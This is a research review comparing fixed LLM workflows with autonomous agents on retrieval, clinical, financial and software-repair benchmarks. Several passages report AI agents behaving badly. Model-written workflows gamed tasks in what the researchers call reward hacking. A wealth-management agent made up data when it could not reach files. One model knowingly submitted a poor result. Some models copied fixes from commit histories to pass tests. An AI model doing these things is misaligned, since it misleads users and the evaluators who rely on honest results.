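NDCG@10 = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

A relevant document in first place scores 1 and one in third place scores 0.5. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Decision | Measure | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
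|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search: finance | F1 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Whether to search: grammar | F1 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Whether to search: Wikipedia claims | F1 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the search | NDCG@10, four datasets | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| How to improve the results | NDCG@10, two datasets | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The agent was better at wording searches, mainly because of a large gain on the general questions. On financial questions the two were about equal. The agent failed on the Wikipedia claims because it looked up only 49% of those that called for a search, perhaps because the model relied on its memory instead. This should happen less with a patient's record, which the model can't have memorized.

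To improve the results, the pipeline used a small reranking model, while the agent could reword its query and search again. The agent searched again in only about 10% of cases, and just over half the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. It scored slightly below basic RAG's 45.5. The Munich result for repeated rounds was similar. A developer could also give the agent a reranker, as Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend.

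Letting the agent control its searches didn't improve the final answers with most of the models tested. On the financial questions, a language model judged 95.5% of the pipeline's answers and 91.8% of the agent's correct when both used the largest model, Qwen3 32B. Only the smallest of the four models did better as an agent. The agent also used about three times as many input tokens and took roughly 1.5 times as long as the pipeline.

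However, a model that can search in several ways can do much better than traditional RAG on long documents. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tested a Microsoft system in which the model can search a collection, look for terms inside one document, and open a long section of it. On 150 questions about company filings averaging 116,000 tokens each, it answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for traditional RAG. The same model scored 94% when given the right pages, so having to find them lowered its score by only two percentage points. The system used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search.

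The size of such gains depends on the quality of the fixed search. In another Microsoft test, which asked for the right web page to answer a question, the agent ranked a correct page first 49.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a single search using the same search engine. But the best fixed search from outside the company reached 27.8%, which cuts the agent's lead by about half. Suresh and colleagues were also evaluating their own product.

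An agent can also succeed without searching well. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested agents on questions about 800 PDF documents. The agents clearly outperformed fixed RAG, and the best matched human searchers in accuracy. But they made up for weak planning by trying many searches, and often stayed in unproductive loops.

### When the choice of searches pays for itself

According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), letting the model direct the search helps when nobody can plan the search in advance, but fixed steps may handle simpler questions more reliably and at lower cost. The hospital-stay experiment fits this rule, because the model's choices helped only when the question didn't say where to look. The Munich results suggest a second condition, that the record is too long to fit in the prompt. The form of the answer matters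 too, since in Synthetic Hospital the agents that searched for themselves beat the single call on diagnosis but not on summaries.

Computing cost alone is unlikely to rule out an agent for questions like those in Munich. At the median times, the agent would take about 26 minutes longer than full context to answer 100 questions and would get about four more right. That is roughly seven minutes of one graphics processor's time for each extra correct answer, or about four minutes at level 3. Either costs little compared with a haematologist's time. The stronger objection is that a better model or written instructions in a longer prompt might achieve the same gain without an agent.

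A hospital that uses an agent needn't use it for every question. When questions come from fixed templates, code can sort them by level. Using full context for the level 1 questions in Munich and the agent for the rest would have given 79.1% overall agreement, compared with 79.6% for the agent alone, and 43% of the questions would not have gone to the agent.

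## Fixed steps against steps the model plans, on nineteen tasks and in deployed systems

Most of the Munich agent's lead came from written clinical instructions. A developer who knows how a job should be done can also code the steps as a fixed workflow. Few studies have compared fixed workflows with letting the model plan its own steps, using the same model and tools for both.

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared fixed and model-planned steps on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, mathematics, planning and health. They ran each task as a hand-written workflow, as a ReAct loop and as a single call, all with DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows scored 0.64 on average, ReAct 0.56 and the single calls 0.47, and ReAct cost more than twice as much as the workflows. The results vary a lot between tasks, though, and the people who wrote the workflows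 put in knowledge that they didn't give the ReAct agent.

### Model calls that look like tools

An ordinary tool is a piece of code, such as a calculator or a database search. Kumar and colleagues also use "pseudo-tools", which look the same from outside but contain another call to a language model. That inner call has access only to the inputs passed to it, not to the rest of the session.

The restriction matters because a model's output depends on all the text before it, so an early mistake in a long session can affect every later step. A pseudo-tool that receives only a patient's note and a list of four values to find has no earlier mistakes in its input. A developer can also test it separately, run it on a cheaper model or replace it with code.

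For each operation, the developer writes a name, the inputs, the type of output and a short description, then separately chooses how to carry it out, such as with Python code, one model call or a ReAct loop. The developer describes the whole task in the same way, so the researchers could switch it from a workflow to a ReAct loop without changing the tools.

### One calculation in three forms

Two of the 19 tasks come from MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes. As an illustration, suppose a note describes a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a blood creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL. The question asks for her creatinine clearance, an estimate of how well her kidneys filter blood. A standard formula for women is

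clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

which gives 0.85 × 70 × 60 / (72 × 1.5), or about 33 mL per minute.

In a single call, the model gets the note and the question together. It has to supply the formula, find the values and do the arithmetic in one answer.

The toolkit splits the job into three steps, which code always runs in the same order in a workflow. First, a pseudo-tool reads the question and identifies the formula. A second pseudo-tool then extracts the woman's age, sex, weight and creatinine from the note, and a calculator computes the result.

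The ReAct version gives the model descriptions of the same tools and lets it choose which to call. It will probably call them in the same order. If the note contains two creatinine results, the model can go back and check which is more recent. But it can also skip the calculator and get the arithmetic wrong.

On the MedCalc questions that use formulas, the workflow scored 0.81, ReAct 0.82 and the single call 0.60. Per 100 questions, the workflow cost $0.15, ReAct $1.20 and the single call $0.19. ReAct cost eight times as much as the workflow for practically the same accuracy. Planning presumably added little because the right order of steps hardly changes from one patient to the next. The workflow also cost slightly less than the single call, so several short calls don't necessarily cost more than one long one.

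### The nineteen results

The table gives the score on each task, usually the share of correct answers, and the cost in dollars per 100 cases. It includes a fourth condition, a single-call prompt that the researchers tuned by hand for each task.

| Task | Workflow | ReAct | Single call | Tuned single prompt | Workflow cost | ReAct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date understanding | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
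| Geometric shapes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.40 |
| Penguins in a table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| FinQA (financial tables and text) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| MedAgentBench (patient record system) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| MedCalc, formulas | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
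| MedCalc, scoring rules | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 1.29 |
| Murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 1.34 |
| Tracking objects in a story | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Assigning people to teams | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| Calendar scheduling | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Meeting planning | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
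| Trip planning | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| Airline fees | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 2.40 |
| US income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| Basketball contract rules | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.49 | 2.95 |
| Word problems with tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4.75 | 7.03 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.66 |

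The workflow beat ReAct on 12 tasks and lost on 7. ReAct never led by more than 0.09, while the workflow led by 0.43 on FinQA and 0.35 on income tax. Without those two tasks, the workflow's average lead falls from 0.08 to 0.04.

The agent loop had its worst result on FinQA, where questions require finding figures in a financial report and calculating with them. On the 300 test questions, the workflow got about 225 right, the single call 186 and ReAct 96. ReAct did much worse than the single call even though it had tools that the single call lacked. Kumar and colleagues don't analyse FinQA separately, but they found in general that ReAct's tool calls often failed because the model got the syntax or the content wrong.

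MedAgentBench is closer to hospital work. Its 300 tasks include ordering laboratory tests and writing prescriptions in a simulated patient record system. The workflow got about 261 tasks right, and ReAct got about 207 at almost exactly the same cost. The single call scored zero because it couldn't reach the record system, so its score doesn't measure the model's medical ability.

ReAct did best relative to the workflow on short puzzles about dates, tables and arithmetic. These questions may vary enough that one order of steps doesn't suit them all. But on the penguin questions, a single call did much better than either ReAct or the workflow. The table fits easily in a prompt, and splitting a simple lookup into four pseudo-tools probably created more chances for error. In retail customer service, where nobody can script what the customer will say, ReAct's lead of 0.04 amounts to two of the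 54 test conversations.

Most of these tests have about 100 cases, so chance alone could easily shift a score by 0.05. The paper also gives a second set of ReAct scores for eight of the tasks. It describes them as the same results, but the murder-mystery score is 0.48 instead of 0.62, and the basketball score is 0.50 instead of 0.59. The second set may come from an older version of the model. Either way, the smaller leads on single tasks are weak evidence that one method is better.

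The cost difference is more consistent. ReAct was never cheaper than the workflow. It cost about the same on MedAgentBench and nearly ten times as much on the word problems.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a design with less autonomy than ReAct, in which the model writes a complete program of tool calls for each case before running any of them. The model can choose the steps but can't change them after seeing a result. This design scored 0.49 on average and cost $0.90 per 100 cases. Its scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.67 on tracking objects, higher than both the workflow and ReAct, but 0.02 on basketball contracts.

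### What the workflow's authors knew

The main objection to the comparison is that the workflows had more human effort behind them. Over about six weeks, each coauthor took one to three benchmarks and tried different tools, loops and prompts on development data. The reported scores come from separate test cases, so the workflows weren't fitted to those answers. But a finished workflow still contains what its author learned about how to do the task. The ReAct agent got the tools and a prompt that the framework generated from the task description.

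The difference of 0.08 therefore combines the benefit of fixing the steps with the benefit of knowing what the steps should be. Giving the ReAct agent the same procedure in words would separate the two, but nobody did this. The Munich study has the reverse problem, since its researchers gave the written procedures only to the agent.

The tuned single prompts provide some indirect evidence. They averaged 0.56, the same as ReAct, at less than a third of the cost, though some used a second call to extract the final answer from the first. Much of their gain over the automatic prompt came from instructions that suggested a procedure. Without such instructions, the average dropped to 0.50. On the MedCalc formula questions, the tuned prompt scored 0.33 without a procedure and 0.86 with one, higher than the workflow's score.

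Two of the tasks, MedAgentBench and retail customer service, require tools. On the other 17, the tuned prompts average 0.62, the workflows 0.63 and ReAct 0.55. So when everything the model needs fits in the prompt, a developer can apparently get most of the workflow's advantage over ReAct by writing the steps down and making one call. But a workflow was clearly better than a tuned prompt on some of these tasks, such as airline fees, where the workflow scored 0.98 and the tuned prompt 0.46.

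The pseudo-tools may also have handicapped ReAct, because people had designed them with a workflow in mind. Kumar and colleagues tested a program that derives new pseudo-tools from records of earlier runs. It labels each reasoning step, groups the labels, keeps the common ones and writes a description for each. With five of these pseudo-tools, ReAct scored 0.75 on the murder mysteries, 0.69 on tracking objects and 0.68 on assigning teams. It beat the hand-written workflow on all three, at seven to eleven times the cost. An agent with tools that suit it can evidently do better than a hand-written workflow, at least on puzzles like these.

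### What a workflow costs to write

The paper doesn't report hours, but its account implies a rough upper limit. If all nine coauthors had worked full time on the tasks for the six weeks, they would have spent an average of just under three person-weeks on each of the 19. But they were also reading the literature and building the framework, and part of the work on each task went into tools that the ReAct agent also used.

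Savings on computing alone rarely justify the work of writing a workflow. The average workflow saved $0.96 per 100 cases compared with ReAct. If writing it took an extra week, at an illustrative $2,000, it would need to run about 208,000 times to pay for itself. The gain in accuracy matters more, since the workflows got eight more cases right per 100. If each wrong answer costs a dollar to correct, the break-even point falls to about 22,000 runs. A hospital whose errors are expensive would break even much sooner. But on a task that needs no tools, the developer should try a tuned prompt first, because it takes less work and may do as well.

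A workflow also needs maintenance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its system. A stronger model can also make hand-written steps unnecessary, as has happened in software repair.

### Workflows that a model writes

People who want fixed steps can have a strong coding model write them. Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

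In one method, the model receives examples of inputs and correct answers, along with records of successful runs, and writes several candidate programs. The method runs each candidate on the training cases, picks the best and sends the failures back to the model for another round. The other method starts with a complete workflow and runs it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then receives the failed cases and writes a revised version, which the method keeps only if the score improves. Both methods produce ordinary code with a fixed plan.

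The researchers compared these methods on eight of the tasks.

| Who plans the steps | Who designed the pseudo-tools | Average score | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0.55 | $0.49 |
| ReAct agent, during the task | Person | 0.44 | $1.15 |
| ReAct agent, during the task | Program | 0.54 | $11.17 |
| Model, from examples | Person | 0.67 | $0.57 |
| Model, by repeated revision | Person | 0.69 | $0.37 |
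| Model, by repeated revision | Program | 0.76 | $0.73 |

Two things inflate the large advantage that model-written workflows show over human-written ones. The score reported for the revision method is that of whichever version did best on the evaluation cases, so part of the gain is luck. And on three of the tasks, the coding models wrote programs that didn't use a language model at all. These programs, some of them hundreds of steps long, extracted the facts from each question by pattern matching and then searched for a solution. On trip planning, this raised the score from 0.21 to 1.00 and reduced the model cost to zero.

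Kumar and colleagues call this "reward hacking", because it bypasses the tools the designer meant the workflow to use. Most of these programs also worked on new cases. Such a program might be ideal for a company whose inputs always have the same format, but it would not work on a doctor's notes, which can express the same fact in many ways. The mystery, object-tracking and team tasks are a better guide to performance on that kind of text, and the researchers saw no such shortcuts there. On those three tasks, the revised workflows with human-designed pseudo-tools averaged 0.73, against 0.62 for the hand-written ones.

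These methods require collecting examples instead of programming. In most runs, the revision method used 70 to 110 training cases per task, each with a known answer. In a wider trial on 15 benchmarks, it improved on its starting workflow in 16 of 30 runs.

### The same agent with vague and specific instructions

A developer can also reduce an agent's autonomy without removing its loop, by telling it more about how to do the job. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, tested this on 12 tasks that an assistant at a wealth-management firm might do, such as calculating a client's net worth, checking the beneficiaries of a trust and arranging a meeting. The agent ran on GPT-4o in a simulated office with a client database, a file store, a chat system and a project tracker.

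Each task had a vague and a specific version. In the trust task, the vague version named the files and asked for a three-column list of discrepancies. The specific version gave five steps, from finding the trust's identifier to writing the file. It also told the agent to use the copies of the files already on its machine, add a column for the difference and upload the result.

Programs checked the results against 49 checkpoints, such as whether a total was right or a file was in the right folder.

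| | Vague instructions | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 | 34 of 49 |
| Tasks fully completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average number of actions | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.137 | $0.124 |

The specific instructions helped without raising the cost, but all ten extra checkpoints came from four of the twelve tasks, and the other eight scored the same either way. If the instructions made no real difference, the four scores that changed would still all move in the same direction one time in eight. The 49 checkpoints make the experiment look larger than it is, because checkpoints within a task depend on one another. For example, an agent that can't open the client's accounts will usually get the total wrong too.

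It is also doubtful that the steps caused the difference in results. With vague instructions, the agent often tried to fetch files from the file store, got a login page or an error, and sometimes then made up the data. The files were on its own machine in both versions, but only the specific instructions gave their location. When adding up a client's assets, the agent with vague instructions never opened the three files it needed and passed one checkpoint out of five. With specific instructions, it passed all five. Adding one sentence with the files' location to the vague instructions might have been enough to get the same improvement.

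Specific instructions made no difference on the three tasks that involved contacting people or coordinating several systems. The agent passed between 33% and 40% of the checkpoints on these either way, mainly because its messages and updates failed to go through. Milsom concludes that finding files and delivering results limited the agent more than arithmetic did. The test used one old model and one agent, so it is weak evidence on its own. But its results agree with those from the tuned prompts and the Munich instructions. In all three, telling the model how to do the task took little effort and often helped.

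### What organisations deploy

Pan and colleagues studied how organisations build the agents they use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full use and six in pilots. They also ran an online survey of people who build agents and received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in use or in pilots. They recruited interviewees through their professional networks and events, and advertised the survey at agent conferences, on an online course and on social media. The sample therefore leans toward people in contact with researchers at Berkeley and similar places, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas.

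Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks. One system for health insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task, but it can't change their order or add a fourth.

The survey asked how many steps a system can take before it needs a person's input. Of the 60 people who answered for deployed systems, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said at most four. Research prototypes tended to allow more. These answers measure how long a system runs unsupervised, not who chooses its steps. An agent that chooses every step itself might still stop for approval after three, and a fixed workflow can run through 20 without stopping.

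The teams gave control and reliability as their main reasons, since they wanted to know what the system would do and have an expert check it. Several also limited the number of steps because the model's plans varied from run to run or because long runs took too much time. Computing costs seem to have mattered less. Teams said these costs were negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose time the systems saved, and many chose the most capable models they could get. The twofold cost difference that Kumar and colleagues measured would probably not have changed many of these decisions.

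None of this shows that fixed steps produce better results. Pan and colleagues describe the organisations as trading some capability for control, which implies that an agent with more autonomy might have done more. For example, a bank could reasonably prefer a system that is right 85% of the time and fails in familiar ways to one that is right 90% of the time but fails unpredictably.

Three-quarters of the interviewed teams also had no benchmark for their task and relied on user feedback, expert opinion or trials with live users. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with a non-agentic solution, such as existing software or people doing the work. Of those, 83% preferred the agent, but this seems to be only ten people out of twelve. The survey had no question about comparing a workflow with a single call or with a more autonomous agent.

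The data are also a year old, and the teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic has since moved toward recommending single agents with more freedom, so a survey today might find fewer fixed workflows.

Only one interviewed team let its agent explore without a set plan. That team was moving code to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system. The agent worked in a sandbox, a copy isolated from the live system, and its changes had to pass automated checks before anyone used them. Most of the other teams had no quick way to tell a good result from a bad one. The insurance team, for example, might not learn of a mistake until it had caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

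## Software repair: the fixed Agentless pipeline and the agents that followed

The Spark team could let its agent explore because automated checks caught bad changes. Programmers write tests for much of their code, so software repair should also suit autonomous agents. But in 2024, simple methods that left few decisions to the model matched or beat many coding agents. By mid-2025, agents led the main public rankings, and some of the best results came from very simple agents.

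### Trying again, at a fraction of the price

In early 2024, several elaborate systems reportedly achieved top scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. All of them ran the model's code against example tests. When a test failed, LDB debugged the code, LATS searched through alternative versions, and Reflexion had the model describe what went wrong before trying again.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared these systems with three much simpler methods. "Retry" called GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when the code passed the example tests. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature, which makes the model's output more random. "Escalation" started with a small, cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

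Warming solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45 in total, retry solved 92.0% for $2.51, and escalation solved 85.0% for $0.27. The best elaborate system was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

Developers had designed most of the steps in the elaborate systems, so the comparison is better evidence about complexity than about autonomy. It also depends on the example tests, which determine when the retry method stops. HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed that planning and reflection might still help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

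### How Agentless repairs a bug

Each SWE-bench problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) filed for a real Python project. The system gets the issue and the project's code and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests then check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether this work needed an agent at all. Their system follows the same steps for every issue:

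1. The model reads the names of the project's files and folders and lists the most suspicious files. A separate search finds files with code similar in meaning to the issue. Code combines the two lists and keeps three files.
2. The model reads the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones.
3. The model reads the full code of those parts and names the places to edit. It does this four times, which gives four sets of locations.
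4. For each set, the model writes ten patches, or 40 in all.
5. The model writes up to 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. Code runs them on the original project, discards any that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. Code runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that cause the fewest failures. It then prefers patches that pass the new test, and submits the one that occurs most often.

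The model makes many judgments along the way, but it can't change the order of the steps or return to an earlier one.

On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems, Agentless solved 96, more than any open-source agent at the time.

| System | Model | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | not given |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
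| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| MentatBot (closed source) | GPT-4o | 38.0% | not given |

With the same model, Agentless solved far more problems than SWE-agent and used less than a sixth of the tokens, even though it wrote 40 patches for each problem. But eight closed-source systems scored higher, between 33% and 43%. One of them, Isoform, was built on an earlier version of Agentless, while MentatBot used the same model as Agentless. The results therefore show that fixed steps beat the open-source agents, but not that they were the best possible design in 2024.

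Xia and colleagues give three reasons why agents struggled. Models often used tools incorrectly. They chose poorly among the many possible actions, and a single repair could take 30 or 40 turns. They were also bad at recognising misleading information, so one wrong step could spoil every later step.

The fixed pipeline avoids much of this. Each call has a narrow question and a short input, and a mistake in one patch doesn't affect the other 39. Having 40 patches to choose from probably helped too, though that advantage comes from repeated attempts rather than from the fixed order.

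### Agents take the lead

OpenAI used Agentless to show what GPT-4o and its o1 models could do on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for fairness. Fixed pipelines and agents still scored about the same on that benchmark in late 2024. The scores below come from *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The pipelines chose among 40 patches, while the agents had one attempt.

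| Model | Released | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 50.8% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 49.2% | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | not given | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 57.6% | not given |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | not given | 72.7% |
| Kimi-Dev | June 2025 | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | not given | 74.9% |

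Between October 2024 and May 2025, the scores of Anthropic's Sonnet models as agents rose by almost 24 points, while AI companies were training their models heavily to use tools and work in loops. The effect is also visible in small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 60.7% in one attempt as an agent, about the same as Kimi-Dev's pipeline, although Kimi-Dev is more than three times as large and had 40 patches to choose from.

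But the table has no pipeline score for Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5, so we can't tell from it how much of the agents' lead came from the loop and how much from better models. Better models helped pipelines too. The updated DeepSeek-R1 scored eight points higher than the earlier version with essentially the same fixed steps.

The public rankings show a similar reversal. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) sorted the entries up to July 17, 2025 by how much freedom each system had. On SWE-bench Lite, which received few entries after early 2025, fixed pipelines without agents had a median score of 27.3%, slightly above the 24.8% for single agents that planned their own work. On SWE-bench Verified, where entries kept arriving, the pipelines had a median of 24.7% and a best score of 50.8%, while the agents had a median of 54.2% and a best score of 73.2%. That gap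 is partly due to early baselines in the pipeline group that ran on much weaker models.

ByteDance's TRAE had the top score on Verified, 75.2%. Martinez and Franch classify it as a workflow with a fixed order of stages and agents working inside them. The five entries of this type had the highest median score of any group, 63.4%. Five entries is a small sample, and TRAE combined several of the strongest models available, but the fixed order of stages didn't prevent a top score.

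### Kimi-Dev: a pipeline as training for an agent

Moonshot AI's Kimi-Dev is one of the few models tested both in a fixed pipeline and as an agent. Its developers first trained it for an Agentless-style pipeline, in which it writes both patches and tests. They then trained it on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as a coding agent.

Most of the difference between the pipeline's 60.4% and the agent's 48.6% comes from the number of attempts. With one patch and one test, the pipeline solved 48.0%, practically the same as the agent.

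The agent showed more potential than the pipeline when allowed repeated attempts. At least one of its ten attempts was correct on 74.0% of problems, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. Both figures assume a perfect way of picking the correct patch from the attempts, which no real system has. Yang and colleagues also don't compare the cost per attempt, and a single agent attempt could take up to 100 turns.

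The pipeline training made it much easier to turn the model into an agent. With about 100 agent records, the model then matched the best single-attempt score that the base model reached with all 5,016 but no pipeline training. The skills of finding a fault, editing code and reviewing a fix evidently carried over.

Training on a pipeline is easier because each step has one answer that a program can check. An agent may take dozens of steps before its final patch is tested, so it is hard to tell which steps helped. This is one reason fixed pipelines remain useful. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a version of Agentless for software repair. It reduced the search for the fault to finding the right files so that the model could put more of its reasoning into the repair.

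### A hundred lines of code

The team behind SWE-agent later built mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. The model writes a command, the program runs it in an ordinary command line, and the model reads the result and writes another. Mini-SWE-agent has no special search tool, file editor or plan.

In 2025, the small program mini-swe-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 72.7% for the same model in a fuller agent system. With Gemini 3 Pro it reached 74%, according to the package's documentation, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. An archived table from the testing company Vals AI lists a score of 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 with the same program, at $2.42 per problem.

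Mini-SWE-agent has simple code and gives the model much autonomy, whereas Agentless has many hand-built parts and gives the model little.

| | Few hand-built parts | Many hand-built parts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the steps | Single call, retry | Agentless |
| Model chooses most of the steps | mini-SWE-agent, ReAct | Claude Code |

The success of mini-SWE-agent is evidence against complicated harnesses, but it is no evidence against autonomy.

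METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests how much a more elaborate harness helps a model that can already choose its own steps. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete in about half of its attempts. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain ReAct loop with the same model in Claude Code, which has to-do lists, much longer instructions and the ability to start subagents.

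The two performed almost equally. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. Raising its token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

METR also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, a fairly simple loop, and in its own Triframe, which is more elaborate. Before every action in Triframe, one model instance gives advice, several propose actions and others rate them. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, which favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, so the value of extra structure may depend on the model.

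Some of the failures occurred because Codex and Claude Code are mainly for working with a person who can step in, and METR tested them without one. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its four-step plan to the end, noticed that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's result may therefore understate how well both products work in ordinary use. The tests also used GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex.

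A company's own harness may still add a few points to a model's score. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, lists Opus 4.7 at about 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's internal harness, compared with the 82.0% from Vals AI. The two tests may have differed in other ways, such as how long the model could reason.

### What the scores are worth now

High scores on SWE-bench Verified have become hard to interpret. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the issue, and others checked for features nobody had asked for.

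That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, so a score of 87.6% probably includes some help from memory or lucky guesses. The projects and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some official fixes or problem statements. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

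OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

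Memorised fixes can help both pipelines and agents, but they make it harder to compare the pipelines of 2024 with the agents of 2026. An agent with a command line can also search the commit history for the fix and copy it, which a model in Agentless cannot do because it is given only selected code. Autonomy can therefore raise a score without improving repair.

Newer tests are designed to avoid these problems. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks are written from scratch, and the agents have no internet access. Hand-written programs check what the repaired software does, so a different but correct solution can pass. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which includes figures from the models' own developers, listed several leading models at between 77% and 79% in October 2026. Scores this high on new tasks suggest that coding agents' progress is mostly real.

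However, these tests can't settle the question of fixed steps because they seldom include any. DeepSWE's public ranking and a separate SWE-bench ranking both run every model through mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench's maintainers deliberately don't tune for higher scores. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes using one plain command-line agent for all models. This makes the models easier to compare, but as Willison points out about the SWE-bench ranking, it doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses. A more useful test here would run a current model in an Agentless-style pipeline with the same budget as the small loop.

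### Better models and better feedback

Many developers conclude from this history that a simple loop improves whenever the model does, while hand-built steps eventually hold the model back. Agentless, for example, considers only three files and shows the model ten lines of code on either side of each place to edit. Those limits kept GPT-4o focused, but a stronger model might be able to follow a fault through a dozen files. If the right file isn't among the three, the later steps can't find it. In about 30% of cases, the patch Agentless submitted didn't touch every file that the human fix had changed.

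Developers can loosen such limits, as the simplified pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade* shows, but they have to notice that a step has become a hindrance and then rewrite it. An agent can start reading more files as soon as it is given a better model.

This argument is convincing for software, where the agent can test its own work. Kimi-Dev gives a rough measure of how much that helps. The agent attempted each of the 500 problems three times. Its first repair, before any testing, was correct in 605 of the 1,500 attempts (40%). After it had run tests and revised its work, 718 were correct (48%).

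Test results also helped the Kimi-Dev pipeline. Using three tests to choose among three patches worked better than taking the most common of 40 patches without tests. The improvement came from the feedback, which a fixed workflow could use as well as an agent could.

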